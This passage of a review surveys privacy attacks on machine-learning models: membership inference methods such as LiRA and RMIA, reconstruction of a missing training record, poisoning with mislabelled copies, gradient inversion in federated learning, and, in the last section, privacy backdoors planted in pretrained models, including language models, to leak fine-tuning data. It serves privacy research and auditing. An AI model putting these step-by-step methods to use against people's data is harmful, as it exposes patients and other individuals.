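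- He can submit altered copies of an image of the kind that developers use in training, and count how many keep the correct label.
- For other kinds of data, he can add random noise to numbers or flip some yes-or-no features at random, and again count the correct labels.

Suppose the outside user submits 100 copies of his neighbour's record, each with a few random features changed, and the hospital's model still returns "hip replacement" for 95 of them. If shadow models correctly label about 93 of 100 such copies for a typical member but only 70 for a typical non-member, the neighbour is probably a member.

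In the paper's experiments, measuring the distance to the boundary worked at least as well as the earlier attack on confidences. The attack using altered copies of images was less effective but needed fewer queries. On non-image data, the noise attack came within 4 percentage points of attacks on confidences, using 10,000 queries. Hiding the confidences therefore makes membership inference require more queries but doesn't reliably prevent it. *OSLO* (2024) notes that these attacks typically need many queries and have difficulty finding many members when false positives must be rare.

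### The argument that parameters add nothing

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that white-box access doesn't help an attacker, because an optimal attack uses the target model only to find its loss on the record in question.

Their proof starts from an assumption about training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. They assumed that the probability of ending up with a particular model is proportional to

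exp(−(total loss on the training set) / T)

where T, called the temperature, sets how random the training is. Models with a low training loss are more likely, and two models with the same training loss are equally likely, however different their parameters are.

Suppose T is 1 and training without the neighbour's record would produce model A or model B with equal probability. A has a loss of 0.2 on the record and B a loss of 2.0. Adding the record to the training set multiplies A's probability by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and B's by exp(−2.0), or 0.14. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 86% for A and 14% for B. Suppose also that the neighbour was as likely to be a member as not before the hospital released its model. If it released A, the probability that he is a member is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.50), or about 63%. If it released B, the probability is about 22%.

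In general, the evidence for membership, measured in log-odds, is

(τ − loss) / T

Here τ is roughly the typical loss on the record among models trained without it. The target's parameters affect this formula only through the target's loss on the record, which a black-box attacker can calculate from the confidence in the correct label. The attacker also needs τ, but τ depends on other possible models rather than on the target's parameters. An attacker who doesn't know the rest of the training set must average over what it could be, which doesn't require the target's parameters either.

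Calculating τ exactly is infeasible, so Sablayrolles and colleagues approximated it in two ways. The first uses the same τ for every record, which reduces the attack to a single loss threshold. The second estimates a separate τ for each record from 30 shadow models, an idea researchers later developed much further in likelihood-ratio tests. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the single threshold was 77.1% accurate and the separate thresholds were 77.6% accurate, compared with 73.9% for shadow training and 69.4% for flagging every correctly classified image as a member.

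They also attacked large networks trained on half of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. A single loss threshold was 90.4% accurate against one network. Accuracy fell to 68.0% when the developer randomly flipped and cropped the images during training, a common way to reduce overfitting. That was less than 3 points better than guessing that every correctly classified image was in the training set.

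Their proof shows only that the best possible black-box attack is as good as the best white-box one, so a white-box attack can still beat a crude black-box attack, such as one that uses a single loss threshold for all records. This happened in one of their experiments, which seems to contradict their conclusion. On a logistic regression trained on 200 images, an attack that compares the target's parameters with those of another model was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. They did not report a result for separate thresholds on this task.

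### The reply

The proof depends on its assumption about training. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, pointed out that the assumption suits a special training method, which takes ever smaller steps and adds carefully chosen noise. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of records and doesn't shrink its steps to zero. With this method, two models with the same training loss are not always equally likely, because their probabilities also depend on the shape of the loss around them, including how sharply it curves in each direction.

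Suri and colleagues derived a new formula for the optimal attack. Besides the loss on the record, it includes how far the record would have moved the parameters and whether the other training records would move them in a similar direction. Calculating this requires the parameters and several training settings. The proof assumes, among other things, that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is bowl-shaped, and that removing one record barely changes that shape.

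They turned the formula into the Inverse Hessian Attack, named after the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. They compared it with a plain loss threshold and with LiRA, a strong black-box attack, which they ran with 127 shadow models (newer papers often call these reference models). In each cell, the first number is the AUC and the second is the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

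| Attack | Purchases | Odd or even digits | Types of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.531; 1.0% | 0.500; 1.0% | 0.507; 1.0% |
| LiRA | 0.644; 4.7% | 0.568; 2.8% | 0.578; 3.0% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 0.703; 13.7% | 0.542; 2.6% | 0.594; 4.1% |

The white-box attack was clearly better on shopping records, slightly better on clothing and slightly worse on digits. However, it assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one being tested, and it is much weaker without that knowledge. To check whether this knowledge explained the attack's success, Suri and colleagues gave it to a black-box attack in another test on shopping records. The black-box attack reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the white-box attack. But LiRA reached 0.767 in the same test without the extra knowledge, so the black-box attack they chose was probably far from the best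 possible.

The reply therefore refutes the general claim that parameters never help, but Suri and colleagues say the gap between the best white-box and black-box attacks remains unclear. Researchers still rely on the older conclusion. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) covers only black-box attacks, on the grounds that they are nearly as effective as white-box ones and that real attackers usually lack the parameters. The second reason holds for a model behind a website, but not for one that anyone can download.

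Suri and colleagues recommend their method for auditing rather than for attacks. A hospital that wants to test its own model before release already has the parameters and all the training records, and it wouldn't have to set aside patient data to train reference models. The model would have to be small, though, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. A million parameters would mean a trillion entries. Approximations avoid storing the matrix, but one took 85 seconds per record even on a small network.

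## Calibrating the test for each record, 2021 to 2026

Most early membership attacks flagged any record on which the target model was confident. A single confidence threshold wrongly flags many easy records. For example, any classifier trained on hospital records will label a 70-year-old with one worn hip joint as a likely hip replacement. The threshold also misses an unusual patient whose record got a confidence of 0.6 because the model trained on it, but would otherwise have got 0.1.

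### How average accuracy hid the problem

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that Yeom and colleagues' loss-threshold attack could rule out some non-members but did not reliably identify members. The test used a classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

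Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, instead of accuracy. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, but an attacker who wants to name a patient mainly needs to avoid false positives. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 people are in the hospital's training set, and the outside user tests everyone.

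| True positive rate | False positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 50 | About 10 | 83% |

On a balanced test, the first attack would be 60% accurate and the second 52.5%, but only the second would give the attacker a useful list of names.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) for this standard. It compares the target model's output on a record with the outputs of models that did and didn't train on that record.

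1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half don't.
2. He takes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. He fits one normal curve to the log-odds from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
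4. He queries the target with the record, converts its confidence to log-odds, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.
5. He flags the record if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which he sets high enough to keep false positives rare.

Log-odds are useful because confidences bunch up near 1 and don't follow a normal curve. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

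Suppose the target's log-odds are 4.0, a confidence of about 0.98, for two different patients. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is

exp(((4.0 − out mean)² − (4.0 − in mean)²) / 2)

| | "In" mean | "Out" mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual patient | 4.5 | 2.0 | exp(1.875), about 6.5 |
| Routine patient | 4.2 | 4.0 | exp(−0.02), about 1 |

The target's output for the unusual patient is 6.5 times as likely if that patient was a member as if they were not. For the routine patient, the output is no evidence either way. A threshold on confidence alone could not have distinguished the two cases. A ratio of 6.5 is still weak evidence when members are rare. If 1% of the people tested are members, it raises the unusual patient's chance of being one to only about 6%. Reaching 83% would take a ratio of nearly 500.

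An attacker can use one batch of shadow models to test a whole collection of records, since each record can be in half of the training samples. But he has to train new models to test a record outside the collection. The offline version avoids this by using only "out" models, which he can train in advance. He then estimates how often a non-member would get log-odds at least as high as the target's. For the unusual patient, 4.0 is two standard deviations above the "out" mean, so a non-member would score that high about 2.3% of the time. For the routine patient, a non-member would score that high half the time.

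### What LiRA found

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks, using 256 shadow models. The last two columns give the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow training (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
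| Separate threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues has the lowest accuracy in the table but finds far more members than the two attacks above it. The LiRA paper describes its attack as ten times as powerful as earlier ones. That holds for these images at a false positive rate of 0.001%, but at 0.1% LiRA is about four times as good as the best earlier attack.

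The researchers also added LiRA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members found from 0% to 1.7%, using log-odds raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%, because the target had trained on such copies. The mirror image alone gave most of this last gain.

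More than 64 shadow models brought little further improvement. With fewer than 64, assuming the same standard deviation for every record worked better, because a reliable estimate for each record needs more models.

Overfitting only loosely predicted how many members LiRA found. Some models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in that number. Detection also depended on the record. When the researchers added 1,000 images with random labels to the training set, these were much easier to detect than ordinary images.

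### Comparing a record with other records

Training hundreds of models for one attack is often impractical. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) presented RMIA (robust membership inference attack), which can work with one or two reference (shadow) models.

1. The attacker divides the target's confidence in the record's correct label by the average confidence of models in general.
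2. He calculates the same ratio for many other records from the population.
3. The record's score is the share of these other records whose ratio it beats by some factor. He flags it if the score is high enough.

In the offline version, all the reference models trained without the record, so their average confidence in it is too low to represent models in general. The attacker corrects for this with a simple rule, tuned by attacking one reference model with another. Suppose the reference models give the neighbour's record an average confidence of 0.40. With the researchers' setting for CIFAR-10, the estimated confidence for models trained on the record is 0.82. The average of the two is 0.61. If the target's confidence is 0.92, its ratio to that average is about 1.5.

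A ratio of 1.5 may not be evidence that the neighbour's record was in the training data if the target is more confident than the reference models about everyone, perhaps because it trained for longer. The test therefore compares his ratio with those of other patients. If his is higher than 990 out of 1,000 others, his score is 0.99. When a ratio can exceed the others by any margin, flagging scores of 0.99 or more gives a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers required it to exceed them by a factor of 2, but changing this factor had little effect on the results.

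These are their results on CIFAR-100, with members found at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| Reference models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: members found | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both offline) | 0.690 | 0.5% | 0.872 | 2.1% |
| 4 (only RMIA offline) | 0.878 | 3.6% | 0.898 | 7.1% |
| 254 (neither offline) | 0.915 | 10.9% | 0.910 | 11.4% |

RMIA achieves most of its AUC with one reference model, but it needs more to find many members at a very low false positive rate. LiRA has a slightly higher AUC in the last row, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues wrote that RMIA beats earlier attacks in every test.

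Other researchers have found LiRA stronger when the attacker can train many shadow models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) gave each attack 64 shadow models. In the setting where models leaked most, LiRA found 29% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with RMIA's 19%. The two performed about equally where models leaked little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues chose LiRA over RMIA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) because it worked better on their language models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (September 2026) still described LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

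Later studies found the offline version of LiRA weaker than first reported. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it was nearly as strong as the full attack, identifying 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members compared with 8.4%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and got much weaker results. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) also got much weaker results in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, where the offline version identified 3.3% of members and the full attack 10.3%.

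### Predicting a threshold for each record

Quantile regression needs no shadow models. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) query the target with records that were not in its training set (non-members) and score each one by how strongly the target prefers the correct label. They then train one model to predict, from a record's features, the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed. They flag a new record as a member if its score is above this predicted threshold. The false positive rate should be about α.

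An ordinary regression model predicts an average. It can be trained to predict a high threshold instead by penalising low predictions more than high ones. With α at 1%, the penalty is 0.99 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.01 for a prediction one unit too high. The average penalty is smallest when 99% of scores fall below the prediction. For the hospital, the model might learn a threshold of 5 for routine hip replacements and 1 for a rare operation. A score of 3 would then be suspicious only for the rare operation.

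Bertran and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They reported precision on balanced tests, which readers can use to calculate the share of members found.

| Data | Quantile regression: precision | Members found | LiRA, 8 shadow models: precision | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% | 0.2% | 93.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 10% |
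| ImageNet | 99.6% | 28% | 98.7% | 8% |

Quantile regression did much better than LiRA on ImageNet, where it had far more records to learn from, and much worse on the two small collections. The ImageNet result somewhat overstates its advantage, because LiRA needs more than eight shadow models and the researchers lacked the computing power to run 64. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked a different ImageNet model at a stricter false positive rate of 0.01%. Quantile regression found only 0.06% of members in that test, the same as RMIA with one reference model, while RMIA with four reference models found 0.45%.

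Quantile regression performed roughly as well as LiRA with 64 shadow models when the targets were sets of decision trees trained on tables of census and other data. Its precision was within 3 percentage points of LiRA's on five of eight tasks and up to 20 points higher on the other three.

### What the attacks cost

A small image classifier takes only six or seven minutes to train, but LiRA repeats that training for each shadow model. For larger models, this makes the attack impractical for most people. The times below come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide.

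| | LiRA | RMIA | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | 64 to 256 for full strength | 1 or 2 for a useful attack, many more for the best results | None |
| Time on CIFAR-10 | 29 hours for 256 models | Under 15 minutes for 2 models, at the same speed | 30 minutes, or 4 hours with tuning |
| Works best when | The attacker can train many models like the target | He can train only a few | He has a great many records |

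On ImageNet, quantile regression took 16 hours, or 128 hours with tuning. For the decision trees, it trained one model, which took about as much compute as a single shadow model, so LiRA needed 16 to 64 times as much.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) tries to get more from each shadow model by training it to mimic the target. Attackers ordinarily train shadow models without using the target, which they query only at the end. A shadow model that mimics the target is partly a substitute, but the attacker uses it to judge membership.

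### Attackers with the wrong model or the wrong data

*ImpMIA* (2025) points out that the standard tests assume an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training settings, has data from the same population, and even knows what share of the tested records are members, which is often exactly half.

A wrong guess about the target model's architecture usually does limited damage to an attack. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ready-made image classifier with shadow models of a different size from the same family, the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 5% to 4%. Guessing correctly how the developer had altered the training images mattered more. Bertran and colleagues found that small mismatches in architecture did little harm, but large ones could weaken LiRA considerably. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that every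 attack it tested on models trained on network data, such as links between products, got weaker when the shadow models differed from the target in both architecture and training method.

Training shadow models on data from the wrong population can weaken an attack more than giving them the wrong architecture. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models' training data shared no records with the target's, as long as both came from the same population. When the populations differed, LiRA found fewer members. In a similar test, Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that the mismatch affected every attack, though RMIA still had a higher AUC than the others.

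An attacker has a more serious problem when his data lacks a whole class. If none of the outside user's records involve a certain rare operation, his shadow models give it a confidence of zero. Any confidence the hospital's model gives it then looks like proof of membership, so he flags nearly everyone who had the operation. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes this failure in LiRA and notes that it also affects RMIA.

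### Better-trained targets

Jebreel and colleagues argued that earlier tests exaggerated the danger because the target models were too confident about their training data. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 94% accurate on new images, but its average loss on them was 71 times its loss on the training images. They trained other classifiers with stronger standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the images. For a third group, they also used transfer learning, in which a developer takes a model trained on public images and briefly trains it further on their own data.

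They also set the threshold using only the shadow models. Earlier tests had usually set it on the target itself, using the true membership labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Using those labels to set a false positive rate of 0.001% guarantees perfect precision on CIFAR-10, because 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is less than one image, so no false positives are allowed. These are LiRA's average results when the attacker aims for that rate without seeing the labels.

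| Target's training | Accuracy on new images | Members found | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier tests | 93.6% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.2% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, plus transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Precision varied widely between targets, and the 66.5% figure had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. An attacker therefore can't know how much to trust his list. If he instead aims for a false positive rate of 0.1%, he finds more of the members for the second kind of target (2.8%), but his precision falls to 22% when 1% of the images are members.

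The better-protected models were also more accurate, so the developer gave up little by using these measures. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that more accurate CIFAR-10 models tended to leak more. The likely explanation is that fitting private data more closely increases both accuracy and leakage, whereas learning from public pictures improves accuracy without requiring such a close fit to the private data.

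Jebreel and colleagues suggest that developers check the ratio of test loss to training loss, which they can do without running an attack. Across 41 configurations, LiRA generally found fewer members when the ratio was lower, and they describe models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable. But models below that limit can still leak. Their ordinary shopping model had a ratio of 1.7, and LiRA found 4.5% of its members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is 45 times what guessing would find. They also acknowledge that scarce data or rare classes, both of which a hospital is likely to have, can increase leakage again.

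### Different members on every run

Jebreel and colleagues then repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with only the random seeds changed. Each run trained 256 models and attacked each one, using the others as shadow models. LiRA flagged 4,833 training images in at least one run, but only 367 of them, or 7.6%, in all 12. For any two runs, about half of the images flagged by either were flagged by both.

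Ranking the images by how strongly they leaked was more reliable. The top 2.24% of each run's ranking also had 368 images in common across all 12 runs, but the 12 top groups together contained only 2,280 different images. Most images that dropped out of the top group fell just below the cut-off. Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to produce a definite list of exposed people from a single run.

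*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found similar disagreement in other attacks but proposed combining several runs and several attacks. If each run finds different members, an auditor who runs one attack once will miss people whom another attacker could find. Combining them makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to release a model, since it can check every flagged record against its own files. An outside attacker can't do this, and combining runs may add false positives to his list along with the members. The disagreement is also partly between different trained models, and the hospital's patients are exposed only by the one it releases.

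## Attackers who hold or shape the training data, 2019 to 2026

Some attackers can do more than the contractor who copied 4,000 of the hospital's 10,000 records. An attacker who knows nearly all the records may be able to work out the rest from the finished model. An attacker who can add records can make other people's records easier to detect, and one who sees the updates exchanged during training may not need the finished model.

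### Reconstructing one missing record

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an attacker who has the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and who tries to reconstruct the missing record.

The attacker can do this exactly for a linear regression. Suppose a hospital publishes the formula days = 2 × score + 1, which predicts a patient's length of stay from a severity score. The hospital fitted it by least squares to data from four patients, and the attacker knows the data for three of them.

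| Patient | Score | Days | Predicted days | Error | Error × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 7 | −1 | −3 |
| D | Unknown | Unknown | | | |

In a least-squares fit, the errors sum to zero, and so do the products of each error and its score. So D's error must be 1, and that error times D's score must be 4, which makes the score 4. The formula predicts 9 days for that score, one too many, so D stayed 8 days. A similar calculation works for logistic regression. Unlike most membership attacks, it doesn't depend on overfitting.

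Neural networks don't allow such a neat solution, so Balle and colleagues used shadow models:

1. The attacker adds one record of his own to the known records and trains a shadow model on them.
2. He repeats this thousands of times, each time adding a different record.
3. He trains another network, the reconstructor, to output the added record when it receives a shadow model's parameters.
4. He gives the reconstructor the target's parameters, and it outputs an estimate of the missing record.

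They tested this on small classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the average squared error per pixel. The baseline in the first row is the error of the most similar picture the attacker already had.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest picture in the attacker's collection | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the target's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
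| Attack without the target's starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Beating the baseline took about 8,000 shadow models for digits and 10,000 for photographs. The target models had not overfitted much; their training and test accuracy differed by under 1 percentage point for digits and 5 for photographs.

The last row shows how much the attack depends on favourable conditions. In the standard test, the target and the shadow models started from the same random parameters and used the whole training set at every step, so only the missing record differed. The attack failed when the attacker did not know the starting parameters, even when the researchers trained 500 shadow models for each of 10,000 added digits. A real attacker would know these parameters if the developer had started from a public model.

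Hardly anyone knows 9,999 of 10,000 records, but Balle and colleagues chose this attacker because a defence that stops him also stops weaker ones. On the digits, differential privacy prevented reconstruction even with a large ε, with almost no loss of accuracy. In its strict form, differential privacy ensures that access to the model multiplies the attacker's chance of a good reconstruction by at most e^ε. If his chance without the model is one in a billion, an ε of 10 raises it to at most about 1 in 45,000. The same ε guarantees little about membership, because the attacker starts with only two possibilities and could go from a 50% suspicion to near certainty.

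### Adding records to expose someone else's

An attacker who can contribute training data can prepare a membership test in advance. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this for a person whose record the attacker already knows, by adding copies of the record with a wrong label. Correctly labelled copies don't help, because the model then memorises the record whether or not the original is in the training data.

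The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that labels each patient by a majority vote among the three most similar records. The attacker adds an exact copy of his neighbour's record with the correct procedure, another exact copy with a wrong procedure, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong procedure. He can then find out whether the hospital's data includes the neighbour by querying the classifier once with the neighbour's details. If it does, the three closest records are the neighbour's own and the two exact copies, and the correct procedure wins by two votes to one. If it doesn't, the altered copy takes the third place and the wrong procedure wins.

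Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these don't count votes. With the usual loss, −ln(p), a record pushes up the model's score for its label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current confidence in that label. An easy record with a p of 0.9999 has almost no effect, so models trained with and without it look alike. The mislabelled copies drive p towards zero, so the original, if it is in the training data, pushes the score back up almost as strongly as it can.

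For one picture of a ship, models trained on the picture gave the correct label a confidence of 99.99% to 100%, and the other models gave it 99.98% to 100%. When the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of the picture to the training data, the ranges became 0.4% to 28.5% and 0% to 2.4%. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that the model had been trained on the original, correctly labelled picture.

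The table shows the share of members found on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacks used LiRA, except in the last row.

| Records tested | Mislabelled copies of each | Found without copies | Found with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 8 | 7% | 59% |
| The 5% that were hardest to detect | 4 | 0.1% | 43% |
| Random images, one threshold for all and no shadow models | 16 | 0.1% | 43% |

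Eight copies made up about 0.03% of the training set. The copies had little effect on the images that were already easiest to detect, since LiRA found 73% of those without them. An ordinary record is therefore much less protected against this attacker than against one who only sends queries. All the copies must carry the same wrong label, because copies with several different labels made the attack weaker than using no copies. The researchers didn't try to hide the copies, and a check for near-identical records with conflicting labels might catch them.

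Tramèr and colleagues also considered two parties, such as two hospitals, that train a model together using cryptography to hide their records from each other. A dishonest party that supplied half of the data, all with the same label, raised the share of the other party's members it could find from 9% to 16%. The cryptography protects the records during training but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

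Limiting each record's loss during training weakened the targeted attack, because the original record could no longer counteract the mislabelled copies as strongly. A moderate limit did little against ordinary LiRA. A very strict limit reduced LiRA almost to random guessing but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and mislabelled copies could still triple the attack's success.

### What a gradient reveals

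In federated learning, each participant, such as a hospital, keeps its records and sends a server only its proposed changes to a shared model. In the simplest version, the participant sends a gradient, which shows how the loss on its records would change with each parameter. People long assumed that gradients were safe to share.

An attacker can use the gradients of a single linear layer to recover its input. A neuron in this layer multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds a bias. A small increase in the bias raises the neuron's output by the same amount, while an equal increase in a weight raises it by that amount times the feature. Each weight's gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the feature, so the attacker can recover the feature by dividing the weight's gradient by the bias gradient. If the weight gradients are (0.6, −0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was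 (0.6/0.2, −0.2/0.2), or (3, −1).

Batches weaken this attack because the hospital sends only a combined gradient. If a second patient has the input (1, 2) and a bias gradient of 0.3, that patient's weight gradients are (0.3, 0.6). The totals are then (0.9, 0.4) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (1.8, 0.8), a blend that matches neither patient's input.

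For deeper networks, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) replaced the division with a search. The attacker starts with a random input and label and adjusts both until the gradient they produce matches the real one. This recovered images almost exactly and sentences nearly word for word. However, it worked only for batches of up to eight images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the researchers used untrained networks modified to suit the attack. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) made the attack more reliable by first working out the correct label from the gradient.

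Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the search but cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommended setting the smallest values in the gradient to zero. But in *Learning To Invert* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues defeated such defences by training a model on other data to turn gradients back into inputs.

An attacker can also learn whether a record was in the training data without reconstructing it. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) studied a dishonest participant who subtracts his own updates from the changes in the shared model. Many text models store a list of numbers for each word, and a batch changes only the lists for words it contains. If every word of a review appears in some batch, the attacker flags the review as a member of the training data. In a collection of health-care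 reviews, this method found every member, but its precision fell from 92% for batches of 32 to 62% for batches of 512, because large batches contain most common words anyway.

The same participant could infer facts unrelated to the model's task. He calculated gradients on his own photos with and without a certain person, then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. While the shared model was learning to recognise gender, he could often detect batches in which half the photos showed that person. These attacks weakened as more people took part. In the image tests, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but fell with more.

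### Federated learning in realistic conditions

*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) points out that most practical systems don't send a gradient for each batch. Each hospital takes several training steps on its own, then sends only the total change in the parameters. A hospital that goes through 500 records five times in batches of 50 takes 50 steps. Every step after the first starts from parameters that the attacker hasn't seen, so he has to simulate the whole sequence without knowing how the hospital grouped its records.

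Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, reconstructed high-resolution images from the gradients of trained networks and argued that averaging over several images or steps does not protect privacy. But Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, later found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, presented at a security conference in 2025, called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They proved that more local steps make reconstruction harder, and in their tests reconstruction worked only early in training. Simple measures such as rounding the gradients were enough to defend against the attacks they tested, though Wu and colleagues' success against similar defences is a reason for caution.

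Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, who received the gradient for a single image and knew its label. The attacker could recover a partly recognisable picture from only one classifier, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch left almost only noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained in the normal way.

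These results are less reassuring for hospitals, because medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the set-ups that Valadi and colleagues found vulnerable. They tested one image per setting and excluded attackers who have a model of what the private images probably look like. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found earlier attacks impractical in a common medical set-up, but built one that worked there. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks on text and large batches also exist.

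The uncertainty affected a pilot project in which two Swedish health-care providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the shared parameters might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project. The project used tabular data, so the results on images don't show whether the authority was too cautious.

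Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of everyone's updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) gives an upper limit on the leakage. This limit shrinks as more users take part but grows with the number of training rounds.

### Pretrained models that store private records

All these evaluations assume the server follows the rules. A dishonest server can send out a model with a neuron that reacts to only one record in a batch, so that dividing the gradients works again. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) found that participants can detect such tampering by looking for improbable weights and unusual changes in the loss.

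*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) used a similar trick against people who download a public model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. The attacker never sees a gradient, so a captured record has to remain intact through thousands of later training steps.

1. He sets a neuron's weights so that it reacts to very few inputs.
2. He connects it to the model's output so strongly that a record that activates it will probably get a wrong label.
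3. The error causes a large update, which subtracts a multiple of the record from the neuron's weights and switches the neuron off for the rest of training.
4. He compares the final weights with the original ones and divides as before. If the weights fell by (6, 2) and the bias by 10, the input was (0.6, 0.2).

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of records this way, including recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly perfect sentences. The tampering reduced the models' accuracy, and the reported results leave out runs in which it ruined the fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim adjusts all of the model's parameters. *PreCurious* (2024) describes tampered language models that leak more even when the victim adjusts only a small part of the parameters.

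Other attacks need only queries. In a separate paper whose main title is also *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with CLIP and with language models so that membership attacks on the fine-tuning data worked better. Feng and Tramèr built in a neuron that only one chosen record activates, which let them test with perfect accuracy whether that record was in the fine-tuning data. The neuron's weights change only if it was, and the change shows in the model's answers.

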